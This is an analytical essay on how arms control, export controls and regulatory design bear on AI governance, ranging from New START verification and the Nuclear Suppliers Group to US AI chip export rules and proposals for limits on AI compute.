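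When the European Commission proposed the delay, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that the Commission was not backing down and that companies needed standards and guidelines before the duties applied. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* also cites reports that large American and European technology companies had lobbied for looser rules. The two explanations are compatible, because the standards were late and this gave opponents of the rules a respectable reason to ask for more time.

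Other parts of the Act survived or grew stronger. The amendment kept the duties on general-purpose AI models, banned systems designed to generate intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material, and gave the EU's AI Office powers to inspect companies and fine them for continuing violations. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were more cosmetic than real and that the EU had only gained time.

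The delay will have some permanent effects, though. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin generally falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. The delay could therefore exempt another sixteen months of products. Companies that prepared early also gained little over competitors that waited, so by Patashnik's reasoning, fewer companies now have a stake in the next deadline. Legal 500 warns businesses not to expect another extension, because the new dates are fixed and don't depend on the standards being ready, but the original date was also fixed and was still postponed.

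### American states and Washington

California's first attempt to regulate the most powerful AI models, SB 1047, would have required developers to write safety protocols, be able to shut a model down and undergo yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mostly on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. SB 53 became law partly because it required less, an example of the tradeoff Downs and his co-authors described between the depth of an agreement and its chance of success.

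State laws then came under pressure from the federal government. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December, Trump issued an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

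An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but the threat of federal action may lead a state to change its law before a court rules. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, while lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were still undecided. The privacy group EPIC said the new law dropped many important safety and testing requirements. Colorado had already postponed the original Act, so the lawsuits weren't the only pressure on it.

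In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a compromise, a draft AI bill that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

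After Democrats won both houses in the November elections, Trahan began rewriting the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. By the end of November, Trahan had published a summary but not the full text.

No federal statute had settled the question by early December 2026. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to end debate, and Trump can still veto a bill. The same veto points that blocked a federal override of state laws may now block a stronger federal law. The states also have allies in both parties. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that in late November the National Governors Association asked Congress to preserve states' authority to protect consumers,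 workers and children.

### How regulators gain and lose independence

A statute also needs an agency to enforce it. From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics argued that promoting the industry undermined safety regulation, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and another agency took over research and development. Congress gave the regulator's five members fixed terms and let the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

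These changes separated the regulator from the promotion of nuclear power and gave it some independence from the president. The Supreme Court has since put that independence in doubt. In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), telling them only that their service didn't fit his administration's priorities. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) reports that the Court upheld the firings by 6 to 3 in June 2026, but said Congress may still protect the members of an agency that exercises no executive power.

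The ruling concerned the FTC, but a court would probably also regard the nuclear regulator's power to license reactors and penalise their operators as executive. Trump had already fired one of that regulator's commissioners in June 2025. Congress had given the FTC seven-year terms and members from both parties so that it would span presidencies. Two days after the ruling, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that federal rules could override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

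A regulator can become less independent of industry without any change in its legal status. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work, and under a system introduced in the 2000s, Boeing chose and managed the staff who did this. The FAA approved the 737 MAX without fully understanding its flight-control software, which could push the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

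Congress responded in 2020 with a law that gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. The agency also took back responsibility for issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some of these certificates. Delegation keeps returning partly because the manufacturer has many of the engineers, and replacing them would take money that Congress has to provide every year.

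### When upheaval creates an opening

Political change can also make new restraints possible. Vaynman argues that states that trust each other can often manage without a formal agreement, while a state sure its rival will cheat won't sign one. Upheaval in the rival's politics makes both kinds of state less certain. States that used to trust each other may then write down what they had left informal and add some light reporting, which Vaynman calls "hedging". A state that expected cheating may decide that an agreement is worth the risk, but only with intrusive monitoring. She calls this "risking".

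Monitoring matters on the second path because it can limit the harm of being cheated. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma example, a government that stood to lose 10 needed at least a 65 percent chance that its rival was honest before it would cooperate. Raising that chance from 10 to 50 percent, the kind of shift Vaynman has in mind, would not be enough. But inspections that halved the loss from being cheated would lower the threshold to 50 percent.

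Vaynman's example is the negotiation of the INF Treaty. In late 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers studied Ronald Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican defeat in that year's elections. In September 1987 Reagan met his officials in a Miami hotel, where they argued over how much verification to demand because they disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate. The two governments signed the treaty that December, and it included far-reaching inspections.

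The case fits Vaynman's theory but doesn't prove it. She admits that there are few precise accounts of what Soviet leaders thought about American politics. Masters and Baumgartner think the turning point was instead Gorbachev's decision to stop tying the missile talks to limits on American missile defence. That concession gave Washington fairly clear evidence that Soviet policy had changed, whereas Vaynman's argument depends on the other side receiving confusing evidence. Her theory also explains only why states sign agreements, not why they keep them after the next political upheaval.

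A leader's reputation affects how hard it is to get a signed treaty ratified. People often say that only a fierce anti-communist like Richard Nixon could have opened relations with China, because nobody suspected him of being soft. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) finds some truth in this for arms control. A dovish president who proposes cuts has less credibility and needs the endorsement of well-informed legislators, who usually ask for more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. Using a formal model and paired comparisons of major treaties, the paper concludes that doves have to make bigger concessions to win the same support, though they don't necessarily fail more often.

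In 1979, Senator Sam Nunn tied his vote on SALT II to a larger defence budget. Such concessions should count against a treaty's benefits, since they may lead to more of one kind of weapon while the treaty limits another.

Support from hawkish presidents has not protected treaties from later leaders. Nixon signed the ABM Treaty, Reagan the INF Treaty and George H. W. Bush the Open Skies Treaty, and fellow Republican presidents later withdrew from all three.

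### Expiry dates and escape clauses

If later governments are likely to want changes, it may be better to plan for those changes. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues in *The Continent of International Law* (2016) that states often limit an agreement's duration because they can't predict how its benefits will be divided. They can then try the terms and renegotiate. An agreement can also include an escape clause, which lets a party suspend a duty or leave under stated conditions. The ABM Treaty, for example, allowed withdrawal on six months' notice if extraordinary events endangered a party's supreme interests, so Bush could leave without breaking it.

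The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how a trial period can lead to a firmer commitment. Some non-nuclear states were unwilling to give up nuclear weapons permanently in 1968, so the negotiators agreed that members would decide after 25 years whether to extend the treaty. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, having seen which countries had built weapons and how the inspections worked. The extension also weakened the non-nuclear states' bargaining position, because they could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse if the nuclear powers were slow to disarm.

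An expiry date makes an agreement easy for whoever is in office to end, because they only have to do nothing. New START survived its 2021 deadline because President Biden, two weeks into his term, agreed with Russia to extend it. It expired in 2026. A fixed end date can also weaken compliance before it arrives, since a party that expects no renewal has less to fear from retaliation.

Comparing how long agreements last won't show which design is better. In Budlong's study, a master's thesis based on a limited set of agreements, those without verification tended to last longer. That could mean that inspections strain agreements, but it could equally mean that agreements without inspections require so little that members have no reason to leave.

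Expiry is most useful where the technology is changing fast and a permanent rule would soon be out of date, but the right interval is hard to choose. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to the three-year override of state laws, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The states would eventually have regained their powers, but they could not have used them on risks that appeared in the meantime.

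## Verified limits on weapons that can be counted

Whatever a treaty's legal form, each government has to verify whether the other is complying. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) consider the main obstacle to arms control to be the familiar conflict between catching cheats and protecting military secrets, which they call the transparency–security trade-off. This trade-off helps explain why states have limited battleships and missile silos but not drones.

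### Why some deals are impossible at any level of inspection

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state (the builder) may arm and another (the monitor) wants to prevent it. The two states are dividing something both want, such as territory or influence. In each period the monitor either offers a division or takes a costly action, which could be war, sanctions or its own arms build-up. The builder decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it can try to build new weapons in secret. An attempt costs money and may fail, but a builder that succeeds can demand a larger share from then on.

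In a deal, the monitor offers a more generous share for as long as it detects no cheating, and the builder doesn't arm. Both gain because neither pays for an arms race or a war. A deal without inspections is possible only if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | The discount factor (the weight given to the next period) |
| λ | The chance that one period's attempt to arm succeeds |
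| τ | The chance that spies, satellites and other intelligence detect an attempt |
| *S* | What the deal saves: the total value in dispute, minus what the two sides would have if the deal collapsed |
| *G* | The builder's gain from new weapons: its payoff once armed, minus its payoff if the deal collapsed |
| *k* | The cost of one attempt |

The right side is what the builder expects to gain from one secret attempt. The left side is the largest reward the monitor can threaten to withdraw, multiplied by the chance that it finds out, either because the weapons appear or because intelligence detects a failed attempt.

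Suppose the total value in dispute is 20, δ is 0.95, a collapse would waste 2, new weapons would be worth 8 to the builder, and an attempt to build them costs 0.1. If an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success per period, intelligence needs at least a 27 percent chance of detecting it. If the builder can arm twice as fast, with a 20 percent chance of success per period, the minimum chance of detection rises to 68 percent.

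Where intelligence falls short, inspectors can provide the missing information. If they learned only whether the builder was arming, some level of imperfect inspection would always make a deal possible. But inspectors may also learn where air defences are weak or how little ammunition is in store. If they learn too much, the monitor does better by attacking than by keeping the deal, and a builder that foresees this won't let them in. A deal therefore needs a level of inspection that deters cheating without revealing enough to make an attack worthwhile.

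Sometimes no level of inspection works for both sides. In the same example, suppose intelligence alone has a 10 percent chance of detecting an attempt, and every 10 percentage points that inspections add to that chance shifts 0.2 of the payoff in a conflict from the builder to the monitor. With the slower builder, any detection rate between about 30 and 75 percent supports a deal. With the faster one, the monitor needs about 88 percent, but the builder can't safely allow more than about 35 percent. This upper limit is lower for the faster builder because a builder that could expel the inspectors and arm quickly demands a larger share, which leaves the monitor with less reason to keep the deal.

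Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that the monitor never receives a false alarm, though they say a modest rate of false alarms wouldn't change the results much. In an appendix, they also let each state arm itself and inspect the other, and the results are similar.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but intelligence couldn't provide it. Iraq had concealed most of its biological programme for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. Inspectors therefore needed access to wherever Iraq might hide such work, including the palaces where Saddam lived and the Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programmes and guarded him. Washington was supporting attempts to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated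 earlier inspection teams.

Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed were at sites like these. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened.

Their explanation of Iraq's behaviour is more convincing than their claim about the war. UN inspectors returned in November 2002, entered presidential sites and found no active programmes, yet the United States invaded four months later. Overthrowing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, so proof of disarmament might not have prevented the war. Even without a deal, the inspections of the 1990s destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons.

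The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 had no inspections. The powers didn't need any for capital ships, such as battleships, because these were the largest warships, took years to build and usually stood in the open during construction. The British Admiralty expected to hear of any new battleship before long from one source or another.

Spies could count ships but couldn't measure their tonnage. The Admiralty accepted the risk that small excesses would escape notice because it expected to detect large ones. Japan and Italy built oversized cruisers, so that confidence seems misplaced for smaller warships.

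Limits on armies and air forces were much harder to check. Conscription let a country expand its army quickly, and factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Inspectors might have monitored such limits, as they had in defeated Germany, but Britain feared that they would discover how little war material it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France found out, it might stop trusting Britain's guarantee against a German attack. The United States worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about its defences in the Philippines.

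The treaties held back spending on large warships for over a decade. After Japanese politics changed, Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. Its rivals could count its battleships, but that gave Japan no reason to stay.

American and Soviet officials recognised the trade-off from early in the Cold War. A 1951 CIA report said that freer inspection would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, verified by inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and Coe and Vaynman report that American officials privately doubted they could accept such inspections themselves.

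The first SALT agreement, in 1972, limited missile launchers without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to reconnaissance satellites, which could reliably count silos but not the missiles themselves, so negotiators limited the launchers. Satellites may not fully explain why there was no such agreement earlier, because a freeze in 1964 would also have locked in an American lead. When missiles became smaller and mobile, satellites were no longer enough, so the INF Treaty needed inspectors.

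The arms races in these three cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This shows that the cases matter, but not how much of the spending resulted from the trade-off.

### Which technologies states have managed to limit

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, graded 24 weapon technologies on two features. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from civilian use. When it is low, a rival needs more monitoring to detect cheating. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, inspectors checking one weapon are likely to learn about many other things. The study has 29 cases because some technologies changed over time.

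| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | 2 cases. Example: long-range missiles since 1970, which the superpowers limited with few obstacles | 16 cases. Example: warships, which states limited and monitored through their own intelligence |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | 6 cases. Example: nuclear technology, for which states accepted intrusive inspections | 5 cases. Example: space technology since 1970, where talks on anti-satellite weapons failed |

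Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration the "dead zone". Its five cases are cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only arms control agreement they found for these cases is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system.

Limits on anti-satellite weapons became harder to verify as space technology developed. In the 1960s, American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American space shuttle. The United States insisted that the shuttle wasn't a weapon but struggled to prove it. Satellites had also become important to conventional forces and to commerce, so inspections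 would have exposed much more than anti-satellite weapons. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

Vaynman and Volpe don't claim that technology alone decides whether states reach an agreement. Their grading also limits what the pattern can prove. They rated distinguishability and integration "high" or "low" by weighing four attributes of the first (physical properties, development, deployment and speed of conversion) and two of the second (range of uses and cost), using their own judgment about how much weight each deserved. Their codebook doesn't require a second person to grade the cases independently.

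It also asks coders to note whether people at the time worried about distinguishing military from civilian uses. Such worries often appear in the records of arms control talks, so a failed negotiation could make coders more likely to give a technology the grade that predicts failure.

Vaynman and Volpe move long-range rockets from "hard to distinguish" to "easy to distinguish" around 1970, shortly before the first SALT agreement. They have a good reason, because the Soviet Union was by then putting military missiles in silos while space rockets still used open launch pads. But Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites with the same agreement, and the two changes came too close together for one case to separate their effects. The dead zone also contains few cases, and its drone case begins only in 2006.

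The study leaves out components and production equipment, including semiconductors and high-performance computers. In a quick grading, Vaynman and Volpe rated both as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. Including them would have unfairly made the theory look stronger, because states had little to gain from limiting them.

### New START from beginning to end

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, took effect in February 2011. Each country could deploy up to 1,550 warheads and 700 missiles and bombers. Each could have no more than 800 launchers and bombers, including those not deployed. As the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains, this limit was meant to stop either side from expanding quickly with spare launchers. Each bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry, so the real warhead totals could be higher.

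Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year. Satellite images can show how many silos a country has but not how many warheads are on a missile, so inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads. The host country could cover the warheads, which let inspectors check the number without seeing the design. The two governments also exchanged data twice a year and sent each other more than 25,000 notifications about movements and other changes. If inspectors had found a missile at a location that didn't match the data, they would have had evidence of a violation.

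The inspections were the first part to fail. They stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The obstacle had become political by August 2022, when Russia formally barred American inspectors.

In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He said Russia couldn't allow American inspections of its nuclear sites while the United States and its allies were supporting Ukraine, and accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases. This is the fear that Coe and Vaynman describe. Russia also wanted leverage, and made its return conditional on the United States ending its support for Ukraine.

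Russia then stopped exchanging data and sending notifications under the treaty, and the United States followed. According to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration*, both governments still said they would observe the numerical limits. The State Department found no large-scale breach, but reported that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have gone slightly over it for part of the year. Inspections could have helped determine whether it did.

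The limits outlasted the inspections by almost six years. The Federation of American Scientists notes that both countries had planned their new weapons assuming that neither would exceed the treaty's limits. Compliance therefore required fairly little sacrifice, so those years are a weak test of whether limits can survive without inspections.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year, without verification, if the United States did the same. President Trump said the proposal sounded like a good idea, but his administration never formally answered. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the administration wanted a new and improved agreement instead. The United States insists that China join, but China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller.

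The two arsenals had been without a legally binding cap before New START expired, although news reports called its expiry the first such gap since 1972. The 1972 limits on offensive missiles expired in 1977 and SALT II never entered into force, but both governments largely observed the agreed numbers until 1986. In February 2026, Axios reported that negotiators had discussed similar informal restraint, under which both sides would observe New START's limits for at least six months. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, replied that any extension would have to be formal.

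Later that month American officials met Russian officials in Geneva and planned to meet Chinese officials the next day. Fakti.bg's *Reuters* (2026) also reports that Russia announced a conditional moratorium on exceeding the old limits. By August no dialogue was under way, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In October Trump said he was willing to discuss disarmament with Putin and President Xi Jinping at a summit in China the following month (An ninh Thủ đô's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026)). But on 20 November the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were still no grounds for early three-way talks (RT's *Рябков* (2026)).

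If the limits disappear in practice as well, the arsenals could grow unevenly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load stored weapons onto bombers within days or weeks, while adding 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines would take many months. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles. If both countries loaded everything they could, their deployed forces would nearly double, though the federation considers that highly unlikely. Neither side can now send inspectors to check how many warheads the other has loaded.

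### The dispute over limits on AI computing

Some researchers want similar limits on artificial intelligence. Companies train the most capable AI models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. Few companies can make the chips, and satellites can find the largest sites. These researchers therefore think governments can count big computing clusters, much as they count missile silos.

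*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty along these lines. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for training GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. Any computing cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility.

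A cluster of 16 chips would need about five years to reach the banned amount if it ran at 40 percent of its theoretical speed. But 16 chips fit in two servers and use only about 20 kilowatts, so satellites could not detect them. Governments would have to track chips from the factory and find the ones already sold.

A country could also link small clusters together. A hundred clusters of 16 chips could reach the banned amount in under three weeks if linking them caused no loss of speed. In practice slow connections would make this take longer, but Kryś, Sharma and Egan warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that new training methods need less communication between sites and could make large training runs harder to detect.

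Other critics reject the comparison with nuclear weapons altogether. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that AI is a general-purpose technology and needs different rules. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, because military and civilian systems will look alike and inspecting them could expose secrets about many other weapons and products. They suggest that governments try to limit what states do with AI instead of what they possess, although others would then learn of a violation only after the harm was done.

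Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a limit on training also misses part of what makes a system capable, because developers increasingly improve results by using more computing power when a model runs.

These objections are stronger against some limits than others. Verifying a cap on cluster size mainly requires counting chips. Verifying a ban on certain training runs requires knowing what the chips are doing, because a company could use the same cluster to serve customers one week and train a banned model the next. Letting foreign inspectors examine the work directly could expose valuable code and the model itself.

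*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes six largely independent methods that might get around this, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. The technical methods are meant to confirm that a developer is following the rules without revealing its secrets, much as the covers on New START warheads hid their design but not their number. But many of these devices have yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

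A numerical limit on AI would also become outdated faster than a limit on missiles. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer would need only one sixty-fourth as much after four years. To keep the same capability out of reach, governments would have to lower the cap repeatedly and find smaller and smaller computing clusters.

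A low cap on AI clusters would also prevent much civilian work. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers could have made limits on armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Inspectors would not have had to tell military lorries from civilian ones, but every country would have lost the use of both. A low cap on AI clusters would likewise spare inspectors from having to separate military from civilian work.

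## Withholding materials and equipment from rivals

Export controls, unlike arms control, don't need a rival's agreement, because the countries that sell a critical material or machine can refuse to supply it. These controls work best at a chokepoint, meaning a material, machine or supplier that a technology needs and few actors control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips with uranium, which it calls the linchpin of atomic power.

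Withholding materials is easier for nuclear weapons than for AI, because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce and have few civilian users, while AI chips are ordinary commercial products that companies buy by the hundred thousand.

Chokepoints also become less effective over time. Scarcity attracts new suppliers, smugglers buy through front companies, and engineers find substitutes, such as using more chips that are each weaker. Exporters that lose sales lobby for exceptions, especially if they think foreign competitors are taking their customers.

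Suppose a country that can import a machine would take 12 years to develop its own version, but an export ban makes it hurry and it succeeds in 8. The ban keeps the machine from that country for 8 years, but it also ends the exporters' leverage 4 years early. Whether the ban is worthwhile depends on when the danger is greatest and how the exporters use those 8 years.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and A. Q. Khan

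India tested a nuclear device in May 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the following year. By 1978 they and eight others, who became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, had published common rules for nuclear exports. They agreed to sell listed items only under international inspection and to be especially cautious about selling plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. The United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate on this during the Cold War because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons.

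The Nuclear Suppliers Group's first list of controlled exports was too short, and Iraq was able to buy general industrial equipment that wasn't on it. After inspectors uncovered the Iraqi nuclear programme in 1991, the group added dual-use goods and required most buyers to accept inspections at all their nuclear sites. In 2008 the members exempted India from the inspection requirement at the request of the United States, which wanted closer relations with India. The exemption let India, whose nuclear test had prompted the group's creation, buy reactors without giving up its weapons or joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

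The worst breach came from a new supplier, a network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. In the early 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands for a firm that helped develop centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. He took designs back to Pakistan and knew which firms made the parts, and Pakistan bought much of what it needed from European companies. From the late 1980s his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. In October 2003 German and Italian authorities diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory to Libya. Libya renounced its nuclear weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on television two months later.

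The Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinated export controls among the established exporters, but Pakistan wasn't a member and Malaysia had no nuclear industry to watch. Still, Libya spent years buying from A. Q. Khan's network and never had a working enrichment plant. Denial was more effective against Libya, which had little industry of its own, than against Pakistan, which had trained engineers and a determined government.

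### CoCom and the quieter submarines

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) restricted exports of a wide range of goods to a few communist countries, whereas the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts exports of a narrow range to most of the world. The United States and its allies set up CoCom in 1949, and it eventually had 17 members. It had no founding treaty, and any member could veto an exception to the controls. Washington usually wanted a longer list than Western Europe and Japan, whose companies traded more with the Soviet bloc.

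In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. The Norwegian state arms company Kongsberg supplied the computer controls. The exporters described the machines to their governments as a simpler, permitted model. An employee of a trading firm involved in the deal reported it to CoCom in 1985, but the sale became public only in 1987, about five years after the first deliveries.

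The companies kept the profit from a sale of about $17 million, while the whole alliance bore the cost of regaining its lost advantage in tracking submarines, which American estimates put in the billions. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and a 1988 law barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years. Japan also increased its penalties for illegal exports. It is uncertain how much damage the machines did, because Soviet submarines had started to become quieter before they arrived, and the American naval spy John Walker had told Moscow how easily the United States could hear its submarines.

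CoCom lasted 44 years because its members shared an enemy, and they closed it in 1994 after that enemy disappeared. The countries it targeted had no vote, so they couldn't block updates to its control lists. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and makes decisions by consensus. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reports that critics accuse Russia of blocking updates to the Arrangement's lists.

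### American controls on AI chips

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial seller of the machines that print the finest circuits. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell powerful AI chips and equipment for making advanced chips to China. It has changed its policy many times since.

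| Date | American decision | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts powerful chips and chipmaking equipment | Nvidia sells China versions with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | Restricts those versions too | Nvidia designs a weaker chip, the H20 |
| January 2025 | Issues the "diffusion" rule, which requires licences worldwide | A new administration suspends it in May |
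| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Washington reverses this in July, then asks for 15 percent of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Agrees to sales of the stronger H200 | Beijing holds up many deliveries |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres | Congress considers stricter laws |

The first rules restricted chips based on how fast they could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia could comply by slowing that connection. The 2023 update replaced this criterion with a limit on performance density. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that the new limit was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips into the equivalent of a restricted one.

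President Biden's diffusion rule, issued a week before he left office, went much further. It required a licence for every destination, with exceptions for 18 allies and partners and a cap on sales to many other countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025 but did not formally withdraw it until November 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

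Trump announced that the government would allow H200 sales to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee, JD Supra (2026) reports. By the government's measure, the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that licences would be refused with a separate review of each application. It limited exports to China to half the number of the same chips shipped to American customers and required an independent American laboratory to test each shipment. The official in charge of export controls said the sales would strengthen the American technology industry. The fee also gave the government a financial interest in sales it was supposed to limit.

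### Smuggled and rented chips

Smugglers have moved many chips to China, though nobody knows the number. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand arrived in 2024. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. According to a congressman cited in The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, accepted in closed-door testimony on 1 December 2026 that some of its chips had ended up in China, but said the company had never knowingly sold to anyone it expected to divert them.

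The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese AI models suggesting that their developers had trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States doesn't allow Nvidia to sell those chips to China. The patterns would be evidence that the developers had access to the chips, but not necessarily that anyone smuggled them, because Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries.

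Renting out computing power had become a large business. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), American officials had previously advised that the export rules didn't cover computing power provided as a service.

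The rule issued in November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H200 chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule can cover chips already installed abroad if a data centre starts using them for such customers. Sales to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil now generally need licences too. Customs officers can't see who is using a chip remotely, so enforcement depends on data centres checking their customers and keeping honest records.

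Exporters have influenced the law as well as the rules. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Nvidia led a successful campaign in 2025, with White House support, to strip the annual defence bill of a measure giving American customers first claim on AI chips. The politics changed in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly lost his job after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. By early December congressional leaders had agreed to put three stricter measures in the next defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed it.

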